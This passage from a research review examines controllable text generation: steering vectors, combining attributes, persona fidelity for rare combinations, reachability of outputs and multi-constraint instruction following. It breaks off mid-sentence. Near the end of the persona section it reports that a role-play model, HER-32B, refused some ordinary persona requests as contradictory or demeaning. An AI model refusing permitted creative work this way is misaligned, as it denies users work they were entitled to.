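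On short everyday stories, C3TG scored 90.4% for attribute accuracy, against 89.5% for an ordinary prompt and 87.5% for model arithmetic. On a second set of stories, its lead over prompting was larger, with 85.6% against 80.0%. C3TG did much better than both when attributes conflicted. When a story had to combine fear at 0.7 with joy at 1.0, C3TG's average error was 0.08, compared with 0.19 for prompting and 0.27 for model arithmetic. Attributes outside the request drifted by 0.16 with C3TG, 0.25 with prompting and 0.38 with model arithmetic.

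But these results support feedback more than decoding-time control. Without revision, C3TG's accuracy on the everyday stories was 65.2%, far below that of the ordinary prompt. One round of revision raised it to 74.2%, and two rounds raised it to 85.6%. Without the conflict penalty, the full procedure reached only 78.5%. Chang and colleagues had left open whether several rounds of correction would help or whether each would disturb another attribute. C3TG's results suggest that they help, as long as something tracks the other attributes.

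C3TG uses written instructions to revise its drafts, but the ordinary prompt got only one attempt. Li and colleagues did not report what happens when a prompted draft goes through the same revisions. The accuracy score also comes from classifiers, which favours a method that revises a text until it passes classifier checks. Human experts rated C3TG and prompting almost equally on attributes in the everyday stories (4.74 against 4.73 out of 5), though they found C3TG more fluent.

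### Learning to push as a prompt does

An instruction in a prompt also changes a model's activity. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, measured this change by running the same answer through a model with and without the instruction and subtracting one activity from the other at each word. Ordinary steering changes the activity equally at every word, but the instruction changed it a lot at some points, such as the ends of sentences and places where the answer could have continued differently, and hardly at all at others.

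They therefore trained vectors whose strength depends on the model's current internal activity, much like the gates in MAT-Steer. They trained these vectors to reproduce the change that the prompt causes in that activity, using only examples in which the answer showed the attribute. The best version steers at every layer.

That version beat prompting on the AxBench concepts, scoring 0.87 out of 2 against 0.73 on Gemma 2 2B and 1.12 against 1.08 on Gemma 2 9B. The gains came from expressing the concept more strongly, but on the smaller model the answers also became noticeably less relevant to the question. Like the other trained methods in AxBench, that version learned from a stronger model's answers, which the prompted Gemma models did not have.

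The most useful result for ordinary users is that they can combine the two methods. The next table compares a prompt, a one-layer version of the new method, and both together on instructions about format, such as how many sections an answer should have. A judge model scored coherence out of 100.

| Model | Prompt (% followed) | Steering (% followed) | Both (% followed) | Coherence, prompt | Coherence, both |
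|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 mini | 72.5 | 62.8 | 89.8 | 84.6 | 82.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 66.8 | 54.9 | 83.2 | 88.6 | 84.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 61.8 | 62.7 | 85.5 | 81.5 | 75.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 85.7 | 66.1 | 93.1 | 94.8 | 94.6 |

Adding steering raised the success rate by 7 to 24 points, with the smallest gain on the strongest model, but it made some models' output less coherent. Steering alone did worse than prompting on three of the four models, partly because five of the twelve types of instruction include a detail such as a number. A single vector for "several sections" cannot specify two sections rather than three, as a prompt can. Heyman and Vandeputte steered only one attribute at a time, so their results don't show that steering can help a model follow a prompt with many demands.

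### High scores and poor text

Stronger steering usually makes the text worse, so a test that ignores text quality can overrate a steering method. Heyman and Vandeputte measured how strongly Qwen 2.5 7B showed traits such as sycophancy at fixed levels of coherence. Ordinary difference vectors scored 74.8 out of 100 when coherence was allowed to fall to 80, but only 34.8 when the text had to be as coherent as prompted text. At that same coherence, prompting scored 71.6 and the new method scored 83.9. In K-Steering, repeated large steps soon made the text incoherent, and its overall score fell to zero.

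Methods that follow a classifier can also fail without the classifier detecting it. *The Illusion of Control* (Bing and Shao, 2026) studied models that turn a text into a short numerical code and then write from it. Classifiers predict attributes such as sentiment and tense from the code. In a method called classifier inversion, an engineer can request a combination of attributes by searching for a code that makes the classifiers confident that all of them are present.

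The search succeeded, but the resulting texts were useless. On restaurant reviews with four attributes, average accuracy was between 41% and 47% on four models, compared with about 42.5% for guessing. A judge model found no fluent reviews among 20 of the texts. The codes the search found were three to seven times further from the training codes than codes that worked, so the writing model received input unlike anything it had learned to use. Adding a penalty for distance from the training codes raised accuracy to 57% on GPT-2 and 53% on a small Llama model.

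Bing and Shao did not test K-Steering, which differs in important ways. It starts from the model's real activity, and in the main experiments it takes one step, whose size a judge has checked for coherence. But it also follows a classifier's gradient, so a high classifier score is weak evidence that the text has the requested attributes.

Independent tests of older systems also give reason for caution. Lorandi and Belz measured how often a text had both the right sentiment and the right topic, whereas papers often report the average of the two accuracies. Prior CTG, which learns its control by training, averaged 75.2%, but only 53.9% of its texts had both attributes right. Multi CTG averaged 37.5% and got both right in 12.5% of texts, the rate expected from guessing among two sentiments and four topics. DExperts, a decoding-time method, scored 50.4% on sentiment alone, which is also about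 chance.

One older method, however, did well at controlling topic. GeDi, which adjusts next-word probabilities in a version of GPT-2, got the topic right in 84.0% of texts, compared with 55.6% for Llama 2 70B with a plain instruction. The comparison includes none of the newer methods described above, and their results still come mostly from their own developers.

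## Whether rare combinations are harder than common ones

A model may fail at a combination like "harder to read but less formal" because the combination is rare, or just because it has to control several attributes at once, in which case it would have failed at a familiar combination too. If rarity causes the failures, developers can train on unusual combinations, and users who want common ones have little to worry about. If the number of attributes causes them, every extra adjective in a prompt makes failure more likely.

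Suppose a model expresses an attribute in 90% of its texts when the prompt asks for nothing else. A researcher then adds a second attribute to each prompt, choosing one that often appears with the first for some prompts and one that rarely does for others. If only the number of attributes matters, the first attribute's rate should fall below 90% by the same amount in both groups. If only rarity matters, the rate should stay near 90% for the common pairs and fall for the rare ones, and the failed texts should resemble the common combination.

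*RADIANCE* (2026), a paper on image generation, describes how rarity could make a combination harder. A model that can draw dolphins and thorns separately, but whose training data hardly ever showed them together, tends to draw an ordinary dolphin when asked for both. Language models can also learn which attributes go together, as the *BIG5-CHAT* models did with personality traits.

Many tests can't show whether a combination is hard because it has many attributes or because it is rare. *Skill-Mix* (2023) tests whether a model can write a short text that shows k randomly chosen language skills, and predicts that the task will get harder as k grows. But random combinations also get rarer as k grows, so either cause could explain a falling score. Chang and colleagues found larger errors when requests went against the link between difficulty and formality. This is better evidence for the effect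 of rarity, because the number of requested changes was the same.

Researchers can test the effect of rarity more directly with characters, because surveys record how often groups of people hold particular opinions and therefore how rare a combination is.

### A liberal who wants a larger army

Liu, Diab and Fried (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Biases in Persona-Steered Generation*, built personas from a demographic group and a stance in Pew Research Center surveys of Americans. They call a persona incongruous if belonging to the group makes a person less likely to hold the stance, as with a political liberal who supports more military spending.

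The study used three pairs of groups (liberals and conservatives, Black and white people, men and women) and, for each pair, 20 stances on which the two groups differed strongly. Each stance appeared with both groups, so a stance that models express badly would lower the scores for both congruous and incongruous personas.

Seven models wrote 50 statements for each persona. The models were two sizes of Llama 2-Chat, four versions of Tulu 2 (a related model trained differently) and GPT-3.5 Turbo. GPT-4 then judged which of two opposite stances each statement supported. The table shows the percentage of statements that supported the requested stance, averaged over the models. Choosing a stance at random would give 50%.

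| Topic | Stance with no group named | Stance usual for the group | Stance unusual for the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 91.6 | 92.5 | 75.9 |
| Race | 89.3 | 89.1 | 81.2 |
| Gender | 83.8 | 82.8 | 78.1 |

Naming a group that usually holds the stance changed the score by at most one point, so adding a second demand had almost no effect on the score by itself. Scores were 4.7 to 16.6 points lower (9.7 on average) when the named group seldom holds the stance than when it usually does. This is very close to what we would expect if rare combinations are harder. The gap also tended to be larger for stances on which the two groups differed more, and that difference explained about a third of the variation in the gap.

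Liu and colleagues suggest that the models overgeneralise from the group. Many of the failed outputs did express the group's stereotypical view, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because the judge had only two stances to choose from, and one was always the stereotype.

Larger models did not consistently avoid the problem. On politics, the gap for the Tulu 2 models trained only on examples was 26 points at 7 billion parameters and 11 at 70 billion. For Llama 2-Chat, it was about 15 points at both sizes. GPT-3.5 Turbo had almost no gap on race or gender, but on politics its score fell from 100% to 83.5%.

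These models are old, and the combinations were not very rare. Liu and colleagues left out any stance that fewer than 5% of a group held. They also found that 44.5% of Americans who call themselves liberal or conservative hold at least one of the ten beliefs most typical of the other side. The experiment shows that mildly unusual combinations are harder than common ones, and really rare combinations could be harder still.

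Statements from incongruous personas exaggerated the group's features less than those from congruous personas (0.114 against 0.146), but they were also slightly less varied in meaning (0.416 against 0.431). Both measures cover only statements that supported the requested stance, so they leave out cases where a model reverted to the stereotype.

Newer models still respond to stereotypes, at least when they draw conclusions about users. *The Personalization Mirage* (2026) tested 12 models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, and measured how often they inferred things that a user's profile did not support. The rate was 44.8% for stereotypical users and 37.0% for those who defied stereotypes, and it was higher for stereotypical users in every model. As with exaggeration, stereotyping seems to decrease somewhat when a profile is unusual. The study did not test whether the models could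 write as a person who defies stereotypes.

### Twenty-six details at once

The experiment by Liu and colleagues used only two parts per persona, so it provides little evidence about long descriptions. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Chameleon's Limit*, built personas from 26 kinds of detail, including age, occupation, politics, hobbies and the Big Five traits. They sampled 2,000 combinations, removed 856 as incomplete or inconsistent, and gave the remaining 1,144 to eight models. For each persona, the models answered a 44-item personality questionnaire, judged 131 moral dilemmas and wrote three self-introductions.

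They wanted to know whether different personas still behaved differently. If they didn't, the personas had "collapsed" towards one another. Treating each set of 44 answers as a point in space, they compared the personas with 2,058 real Americans on three measures:

- **Coverage** is the share of real people who have at least one persona nearby, where "nearby" depends on the distance to that person's closest human neighbours.
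- **Clustering** compares the distance from random points to the nearest persona with the distance between neighbouring personas. A value near 0.5 means a random scatter and a value near 1 means tight clumps.
- **Complexity** estimates in how many independent directions the answers vary locally.

| | Coverage | Clustering | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 1.00 | 0.57 | 14.4 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.80 | 0.71 | 7.3 |
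| Qwen3 32B | 0.64 | 0.70 | 5.1 |
| CoSER-Llama 8B | 0.16 | 0.91 | 4.6 |
| MiniMax-M2-Her | 0.06 | 0.50 | 22.3 |

No model came close to real people on all three. CoSER-Llama, a model trained for role-play, answered "3" (neither agree nor disagree) 83.7% of the time. MiniMax-M2-Her's answers were varied but unlike those of real people.

Some of this collapse may come from the personas. Their descriptions set each Big Five trait to low, neutral or high, and the questionnaire measures those same five traits. A model that followed the descriptions perfectly could therefore produce clumps, and its answers might vary in only about five directions. Most of the models' answers varied in roughly that many.

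The self-introductions show which details of a persona the models keep in ordinary writing. On average, 89% mentioned the persona's gender, 86% the country, 57% the politics, 30% the age and 23% the social class. A program counted these mentions by searching for keywords, which probably made the figure for gender too high. For non-binary personas, words as common as "they" and "their" counted as a mention. For men, the list included "he" followed by a space, which a simple text search would also find in "the". The low figures for age and class are more convincing, because the models scored low even though the keywords included ambiguous words like "school" and "modest".

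The number of details could explain these omissions at least as well as rarity could. A writer given 26 details to include will leave some out even if they describe an ordinary person. Xiao and colleagues deliberately included unusual people but did not compare them with typical ones, so their results cannot show whether rarity made the collapse worse.

More direct evidence comes from HER-32B, another role-play model, which sometimes refused to introduce a persona on the grounds that it was contradictory. Its refusals cited an accountant's lack of education, and also the combination of high neuroticism and low agreeableness, described as a poor fit for a stable accounting career. Xiao and colleagues rightly point out that neurotic, disagreeable accountants exist. An accountant with no education is much stranger, though, and the objection to it is reasonable. Xiao and colleagues do not report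 how often the model refused.

### Predicting an unusual opinion

Chu, Pong and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Persona Steering under Incongruity via Dual-Stream Refinement*, call a person's answer to a question incongruous if people with the same background are unlikely to choose it. For example, a climate activist might oppose phasing out coal because of worries about the power grid.

In practice they count any answer that differs from the group's most common one as incongruous, which covers 61% of their 9,106 cases. With four options, this could include an answer that a third of the group chose.

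The QuirkyMind method trains a model to represent a person in two ways. The model reads the person's background as ordinary text, and it also receives a summary of that text as 32 vectors, which it processes like extra words. Training alternates between two goals. The first is to move the model's internal representation towards the person's real answer and away from the other options, and the second is to make the wording of that answer more likely. A final stage trains small additional weights for the task. The method also uses the person's answers to earlier questions.

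The table shows how often the models predicted a real respondent's answer to a multiple-choice question, in percent.

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Mistral 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt, common answers | 28.6 | 29.3 | 28.5 |
| Plain prompt, unusual answers | 28.4 | 27.8 | 26.8 |
| QuirkyMind, common answers | 35.4 | 39.8 | 40.6 |
| QuirkyMind, unusual answers | 33.9 | 36.5 | 38.2 |

QuirkyMind improved on plain prompting by 5.5 to 12.1 points, but it helped slightly more with common answers than with unusual ones on all three models. That is not what one would expect from a method that specifically repairs incongruity. It also had more information, since the plain prompt included no earlier answers. (The paper gives Llama an overall score of 40.7% with QuirkyMind, which cannot be right if the separate scores are, because an average cannot exceed both of its parts.)

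With a plain prompt, rarity made a difference of only 0.2 to 1.7 points. Liu and colleagues told the model which stance to express, while the plain prompt in the QuirkyMind experiment gave little more than a person's politics and income and left the model to guess the opinion, so the two results don't necessarily conflict. If the model had relied on accurate stereotypes, it would have done well on common answers and badly on unusual ones. Instead it did badly on both, scoring not far above the 25% expected from guessing among four options. All three models scored 13.8% on politics, which suggests that they gave the same answers whoever the person was.

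Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, found a similar weakness, though they did not vary rarity. When six models simulated the opinions of 391 people in the UK, they chose neutral positions too often. Giving the models each person's demographics and personality did not consistently improve the results. When models predict individuals this poorly, a small gap in performance between common and unusual opinions is little evidence that unusual ones are no harder.

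### Traits that are hard to reach on their own

A rare combination may also fail because one of its parts is hard to produce alone. Miehling, Desmond and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Prompt Steerability of Large Language Models*, measured how hard 32 individual traits were to produce in six small models. They put k statements about a trait into the prompt as principles, such as "It's important to keep very organized and clean", then asked whether the model would make other statements about the same trait.

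Let p be the distribution that describes how strongly the model's answers show the trait without any principles, and pₖ the distribution with k of them. Let p⁺ and p⁻ be the distributions if every answer favoured or opposed the trait. The index for steering towards the trait is

γ⁺ = [W(p, p⁺) − W(pₖ, p⁺)] / W(p⁺, p⁻)

where W is the Wasserstein distance, the average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. The index for steering away, γ⁻, replaces p⁺ with p⁻ in the numerator. Both are roughly the change in the average answer, as a share of the whole scale.

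The models were generally easier to move away from a trait than towards it. A single principle moved Llama 3 8B by an average of 0.22 towards a trait and 0.56 away from it. Much of this difference comes from the model's starting scores. Without any principles, its average score for agreeableness was already 0.978, so perfect steering could add only about 0.02. Its starting scores average 0.75 over all 32 traits, which leaves about three times as much room to fall as to rise. Miehling and colleagues present the index as accounting for the starting point, but it divides by the whole scale, so a high starting score still limits the possible increase.

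Limited room to move on the scale is only part of the explanation. IBM's Granite 7B started at an average of about 0.68 but moved only 0.05 towards a trait and 0.16 away from it, so it was hard to steer in both directions. Miehling and colleagues add that alignment training moves a model's default behaviour towards particular values, which can make it harder to get the model to adopt other personas.

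Their benchmark can't measure combinations, because it labels each statement for only one trait. But it shows why a test of whether rare combinations are harder has to test each attribute alone first. If a model fails to write as a warm, sociable narcissist, the narcissism alone may be the obstacle. Quality can also differ between single attributes. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) found that self-descriptions of non-binary personas were much less varied than those of male personas, even with no unusual second trait involved.

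### Impossible, forbidden or misjudged

An apparent effect of rarity can have other causes. For example, some combinations are contradictory, and a model should fail at those. The 5% minimum that Liu and colleagues set makes contradictory combinations unlikely in their data. The QuirkyMind answers come from real respondents, so every combination there is possible.

A poorly defined request is a harder explanation to rule out. Liu and colleagues asked for statements that the persona would agree with and others would not. For a liberal who wants a larger army, "others" could mean conservatives, and a model might then write about welfare or immigration. The persona would agree with such a statement, but it would not be about the army.

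Safety training can block a persona no matter how common it is. HER-32B refused to write as someone with an intellectual disability, citing rules against demeaning portrayals. A model may also resist expressing a particular opinion, but that cannot explain the gap in the table from Liu and colleagues, since the same opinions appeared with both groups. Safety training could explain the gap only if it discouraged a particular pairing, such as a Black speaker who thinks that people exaggerate racism.

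Finally, the model used as judge may have the same stereotypes as the model that wrote the text. GPT-4's labels closely matched people's on 1,200 statements (an F1 score of 96.3%), although that check left out ambiguous statements and the output of two of the models. GPT-4 was given only the statement and the two stances, not the persona's group. But models often named the group in the statement, with openings such as "As a politically conservative individual", which could have influenced GPT-4's label when the rest of the statement was unclear. The risk may be greater for style. For example, a judge that associates difficult words with formality could mark a difficult but informal text as a failure.

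### How to separate rarity from difficulty

Research on ciphers offers a good model for an experiment on rare combinations. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) asked models to decode sentences in which each letter had moved 13 places along the alphabet. The procedure stayed the same while the likelihood of the correct answer varied. According to *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025), GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages when the answer was a likely sentence and 13% when it was an unlikely series of words. OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, did better, but its accuracy still varied with the likelihood of the answer. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024) reports accuracy from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely.

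A test of style could copy this design by crossing two attributes, such as difficulty and formality. The common pairs are difficult-formal and easy-informal, and the rare ones are difficult-informal and easy-formal. Every setting appears once in a common pair and once in a rare one, so a setting that is hard in itself lowers both averages equally. If the success rates were 90% and 86% for the common pairs and 72% and 68% for the rare ones, the averages would be 88% and 70%, a gap of 18 points. Comparing the common pairs with requests for a single attribute would show how much success drops when a request specifies two attributes instead of one. Human writers should first produce all four kinds of text to show that each is possible, and readers who don't know what the writers were asked for should score the texts.

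Rare pairs of attributes might be harder to write for reasons unrelated to the model's training. To test this, researchers could train two copies of a small model on texts that differ only in which pairs are common. Prose that is both difficult and informal, for example, would be rare for one copy and common for the other. Both copies would then receive the same requests. If each copy did worse on the pairs it had seldom seen, rarity would be the cause. If both did worse on the same pairs, those pairs would be harder in themselves.

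## Whether the wanted text is out of reach or only unlikely

When a prompt for a slightly funny, moderately persuasive email fails, the model may be unable to write such an email, in which case somebody has to train it or switch to another model. Or the model may be able to write one but be unlikely to in response to that prompt, and then the user can reword the prompt or ask for more drafts.

A model that samples its words is almost never strictly "unable" to write a text, because it gives every possible next word a probability above zero. *Taming AI Bots* (Soatto, Tabuada and colleagues, 2023) makes a similar point about meanings, which it defines as groups of equivalent sentences. It argues that a well-trained model can reach any meaning, "albeit with small probability", and treats reaching it almost certainly as a separate, stronger property. A one-in-a-million chance of the right email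 is useless to the person who needs it, so the practical question is how likely different prompts make that email.

### Reproducing the model's own output

Vafa, Bentley and colleagues (2025), in *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable*, found a way to separate the two explanations. They showed people an image or text that a model had produced and asked them to get the same model to produce it again. The model was clearly able to produce the target, since it had already done so once.

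They split a user's loss into two parts. If r is how well an output serves the user, then

best r imaginable − r obtained = (best r imaginable − best r the model can produce) + (best r the model can produce − r obtained)

The first bracket is the producibility gap and the second is the steerability gap. Suppose the user would give the best imaginable email a 10, the best email the model could write a 9, and the email they actually get a 6. The producibility gap is 1 and the steerability gap is 3, so better prompting could recover at most 3 points. When the target is the model's own output, the producibility gap is zero, so any shortfall is a steerability gap. Chang and colleagues use "steerability" more broadly, and their steering error includes both gaps.

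The main study covered ten image models, including DALL-E 3 and several versions of Stable Diffusion. It used 554 target images and 277 participants, who had five tries at prompting a model to match each target. Other people judged that they would be unsatisfied with 60% of the attempts as substitutes for the target, and very satisfied with only 10%. The fifth image was closer to the target than the first in 62% of cases, where 50% would mean no progress.

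Poor descriptions were only part of the problem, because many participants described the target reasonably well and the model still made something else. In 54% of cases, judges thought that a participant's first prompt described the target better than it described the image the model had made from it. For the last prompt, the figure was 62%.

Participants also learned less from their mistakes than it seemed. Vafa and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite participants' first prompts without seeing the target or the resulting image. When GPT-4o had as many rewrites as the participants, its best one achieved 52% of the improvement participants achieved. With 20 rewrites, the figure was 87%. Much of the benefit of refining a prompt may come from having several tries.

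A smaller study tested five language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each model had rewritten news headlines in a particular style and tone, and 62 people tried to reproduce these target rewrites with five prompts. They could use words from the original headline but not from the target. Raters were very satisfied with about 18% of the results. The last attempt was closer to the target than the first in 47% of cases, which is no better than chance.

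This is good evidence that users can fail to get a text that a model is able to produce, but the task was harder than an ordinary request. Someone who wants a slightly funny email would accept many different emails, whereas the participants needed one particular headline and could not use its words. Random sampling may also explain part of the gap, since even the prompt that produced the target might produce a different headline the next time.

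### Choosing instead of rewording

Vafa and colleagues then had participants choose images instead of rewording their prompts. Participants wrote one prompt for Stable Diffusion 1.4, an older image model. In each of several rounds, the system offered two variations on the current image, and participants picked one or kept the current image. In one version, reinforcement learning with simulated users determined how different the variations should be. Some targets were ordinary pictures, and others were patterned tiles, which are hard to describe in words. The gains in the table show how much an automatic score of similarity to the target increased from the first image to the last.

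| Method | Pictures: average gain | Pictures: users who improved | Tiles: average gain | Tiles: users who improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting the prompt | 0.025 | 54.7% | 0.029 | 56.2% |
| Choosing variations | 0.040 | 62.0% | 0.053 | 66.8% |
| Choosing, with reinforcement learning | 0.053 | 74.2% | 0.072 | 70.7% |

The best version more than doubled the average gain, although the share of users who improved rose much less. Some of the advantage probably comes from being able to keep the current image, since participants who rewrote prompts were judged on their fifth image even if the third had been better. Still, the image model's weights didn't change, so it must already have been able to produce the closer images.

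For text, the nearest equivalent would be to ask for several drafts, pick the best and ask for variations on it. The study did not test this.

### Prompts that nobody would write

A model may never have produced a rare combination of attributes, so there is no output to show people. For such cases, researchers have borrowed the idea of a reachable set from control theory, the branch of engineering that studies how to steer systems such as aircraft. For a given starting text, a model's reachable set contains every output that some prompt would make it produce.

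Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Magic Word?*, searched for such prompts on Falcon-7B, Falcon-40B and Llama-7B. They took starting texts of 8 to 32 tokens (words or pieces of words) from Wikipedia and placed a prompt of up to ten tokens before each one. The search succeeded if the target became the model's most likely next token.

The search succeeded over 97% of the time on all three models when the target was the token that actually came next in Wikipedia. It succeeded at least 85% of the time when the target was one of the 75 tokens the model ranked most likely. For Falcon-7B, it succeeded on 46% of targets drawn evenly from the whole ranking. Prompts of four or fewer tokens were enough to make some of the least likely tokens the most likely, and among the targets that the search reached, unlikely ones needed prompts about as long as likely ones did. A low probability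 under one prompt is therefore weak evidence that an output is out of reach.

But these results show only that some string of tokens works, which is little evidence that a plain instruction would. The search algorithm swaps tokens to raise the target's probability, whether or not the resulting prompt means anything, and for longer prompts it needs access to the model's internal calculations.

These results are even weaker evidence about whole texts, because each target token had its own prompt, whereas an email needs one prompt that works for all its words. Bhargava and colleagues left longer outputs to later work. They also note that their figures are lower limits, because a failed search does not prove that no prompt exists.

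*How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?* (Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues, 2026) applies a counting argument to whole texts. A model calculates with limited precision, so it can distinguish only a limited number of prompts of a given length. The number of possible texts multiplies with every added token, and beyond a certain length it exceeds the number of distinguishable prompts. If the model always picks the most likely next token, each prompt leads to only one text, so most texts of that length have no prompt that produces them.

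In experiments on models with up to 3 billion parameters, Meyer and colleagues optimised the prompt's internal vectors directly instead of choosing words. Success at producing the wanted text stayed high up to a certain text length and then fell sharply. The length at which this happens grows in proportion to the length of the prompt. Passages from books remained reachable at greater lengths than random strings of tokens.

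This argument does not show that the email is out of reach, because it is about exact texts and the user would accept any of a huge number of texts. With a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁴⁸ possible texts of 100 tokens, but six attributes with five levels each have only 15,625 combinations. A model could be unable to produce nearly all of those texts and still be able to produce an example of every combination.

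Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans (2026) argue the opposite in *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding*. They show that a language model can carry out any computation if a simple program keeps feeding it pieces of a growing text. With a suitable prompt, a Llama 4 model correctly followed all 1,857 rules of a system that can imitate any computer. They conclude that a prompt exists for any computable behaviour, so in principle a user can blame every failure on the prompt. In their view, training makes the right prompt easier to find but doesn't expand what the model can do.

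But they prove the same thing for untrained networks with random weights, using a specially learned code for the input. Nobody could get such a network to write an email by asking for one, so a proof that a suitable prompt exists doesn't help a person write it.

### How many samples it takes

*GenCtrl*, a toolkit from Apple, tests something closer to ordinary use. Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *GenCtrl*, choose a range of prompts that a user might plausibly write, sample the model's responses and measure an attribute in each. They distinguish three properties:

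- **The reachable set** contains the levels that the model produces from a given opening, using the prompts under test.
- **The controllable set** contains the levels that it can reach from every opening. In the experiments, 90% of openings was enough.
- **Calibration** is how closely the level produced matches the level requested.

A model can do well on the first two and badly on the third. In one experiment, the image models FLUX-s and SDXL produced the full range of colour saturation, but the level requested had almost no effect on the level produced (the correlation was below 0.1).

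To estimate a reachable set, the researchers divide the possible outcomes into N bins, such as ten bands of formality. They choose a probability p, below which they ignore a bin, and an acceptable risk δ of missing any bin that matters. The number of samples m must satisfy

m ≥ max(N, log(δ/N) / log(1 − p))

A single sample misses a bin of probability p with probability 1 − p, so m samples all miss it with probability (1 − p)^m. The chance of missing at least one of N such bins is at most N(1 − p)^m. Setting this bound equal to δ and solving for m gives the fraction in the formula. The number of samples must also be at least N, because each sample falls into only one bin.

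For ten bins with p = 0.05 and δ = 0.05, the fraction is log(0.005)/log(0.95) ≈ 103.3, so 104 samples are enough. Cheng and colleagues checked this on Gemma 3 4B by repeating the procedure 200 times. They found that 104 samples gave the guaranteed reliability, and that about 40 would have been enough.

For all 15,625 combinations, p is at most 1/15,625, which is the probability of each one if the prompts request them equally often and the model always complies. With δ still at 0.05, the formula gives about 198,000 samples. A judge model that scores each attribute separately would have to give nearly 1.2 million scores. If the rarest combination is a hundred times less likely than 1/15,625, the number of samples rises to almost 20 million.

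Estimating controllability takes more samples, because the researchers have to repeat the sampling from many openings. With the paper's settings and ten bins, one valid plan uses 64 openings with 198 samples each, or 12,672 dialogues for a single attribute. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that the method scales badly to fine distinctions on several attributes and suggest using fewer, broader bins.

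The guarantee also covers only the prompts in the test. If a level never appears in 104 samples, it is unlikely to have a probability of 5% or more under those prompts. It could still appear once in a thousand attempts, or regularly under a different prompt.

### Formality with and without examples

The main *GenCtrl* experiment on text shows how much the prompt can matter. Cheng and colleagues asked SmolLM3 3B, Qwen3 4B and Gemma 3 4B for short stories at formality levels between 0 and 1, and scored the stories with a classifier. After a miss, they told the model both the requested level and the level it had produced, for up to five turns. A level counted as reached if the model came within 0.1 of it. The researchers had first checked that some input could produce the requested levels, including both extremes.

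With a plain request, none of the models covered the whole range of formality within five turns, and all of them leaned towards formal writing. When the prompt also contained five example sentences labelled with their formality, Qwen and Gemma covered the whole range by the fifth turn, while SmolLM3 still did not. Because Qwen and Gemma had the same weights in both conditions, they could already produce the missing levels when given the plain request, even though they did not.

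The transcripts are less impressive than the coverage. Qwen tended to take the example closest to the requested level and change a few words. One example, labelled 25% formal, was "Wow I'm so tired." Asked for 25.65%, Qwen wrote "wow i'm so tired of this weather", which scored 12.27%. After feedback it wrote "i'm really fed up with the rain today", which scored 25.24%. That is very close to the target, but the model was free to write about anything, whereas a user may need text on a specific topic, such as an email about a late delivery.

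Feedback sometimes caused the models to overshoot. In another transcript, the target was 96.31%, but Qwen's sentences stayed near 99.6% despite repeated messages that they were too formal, and its fifth attempt was identical to its second. For Qwen and Gemma, one turn with examples covered more of the range than five turns of feedback without examples, but for SmolLM3, feedback helped more than examples did.

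Among Qwen models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, larger models also covered more of the formality range. But with a plain request, even the 14-billion-parameter model missed the requested level by about 0.25 on average, compared with 0.33 for levels chosen at random.

A model's control of one attribute was a poor predictor of its control of another. When given five examples and asked for an average word length between 2 and 10 letters, Qwen could reliably reach only 7% of that range, compared with 18% for SmolLM3 and 61% for Gemma. Qwen often wrote stock sentences such as "A cat sat on a mat." But it had perfect control over whether a number was odd or even, and Gemma did not. All these experiments set a single attribute, so they don't show whether examples would also get models to produce missing combinations.

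### What a failed search proves

One good email among a hundred drafts proves that the model can write one. Chang and colleagues showed the same for rewrites with best-of-128 sampling, and then made good rewrites much more common with reinforcement learning.

A search that finds nothing proves much less. If each attempt succeeds with probability q, then N independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − q)^N. The table shows the highest q that still leaves a 5% chance of only failures.

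| Attempts, all failed | Highest success rate not ruled out |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 128 | 2.3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 46,800 | 1 in 15,625 |

When a user gives up after five failed drafts, the prompt might still work nearly half the time. Even after 128 failures, it might still work once in every 43 attempts. The number in the last row is smaller than the 198,000 samples above because it is for one combination rather than all of them at once.

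The table assumes the attempts are independent, which overstates how much repeated attempts help. If the model always picks the most likely next word, 128 attempts with the same prompt give 128 identical emails. Varying the prompt widens the search, and the *GenCtrl* examples show that this can produce levels that a plain request misses.

The search also depends on accurate scores, and accuracy matters more as the target gets rarer. Suppose a combination appears once in 15,625 drafts and the judge model wrongly accepts 1% of the others. The search will then turn up about 156 false successes for every real one, so a person has to read the winning draft before it counts as proof that the model can produce the combination.

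The result of a search helps a developer decide how to train. Reinforcement learning can build on a combination that appears in perhaps 1% of drafts, but if the combination never appears, the developer needs examples by human writers. A user with the same 1% success rate would have to read about a hundred drafts to find one good email, and would do better to start by adding a few examples to the prompt.

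## Why many simultaneous instructions fail, and whether stronger models escape

A model that follows ten instructions when given them one at a time often breaks at least one when given all ten together. One possible reason is accumulation. The model has some chance of failing each instruction, so a longer list makes at least one failure more likely. The other possible reason is interference, in which adding one instruction makes the others harder to follow.

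The two explanations lead to different forecasts. If failures only accumulate and a model follows each instruction with probability p, it can follow log 0.5 / log p instructions together half the time. That is about 7 instructions when p is 0.9, 14 when it is 0.95 and 69 when it is 0.99. Halving the error rate roughly doubles that number, so ordinary progress would keep shrinking the problem. If instructions interfere, a model could follow each one almost perfectly on its own and still fail on the whole list, and the user would have to find the ones that clash.

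### Up to twelve constraints at once

Vasileva built the Constraint Saturation Evaluation to measure how success falls as the number of constraints grows. It has 36 types of constraint, such as avoiding a given word, writing an exact number of paragraphs or making each sentence longer than the last. A program combines 1 to 12 of them with a topic and discards sets that no text could satisfy. At 12 constraints, it discards about 98% of random sets. Fifteen models answered 4,527 prompts, and verifiers made all 369,753 checks without a judge model.

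With k constraints in the prompt, the average share of individual constraints that the models met closely follows

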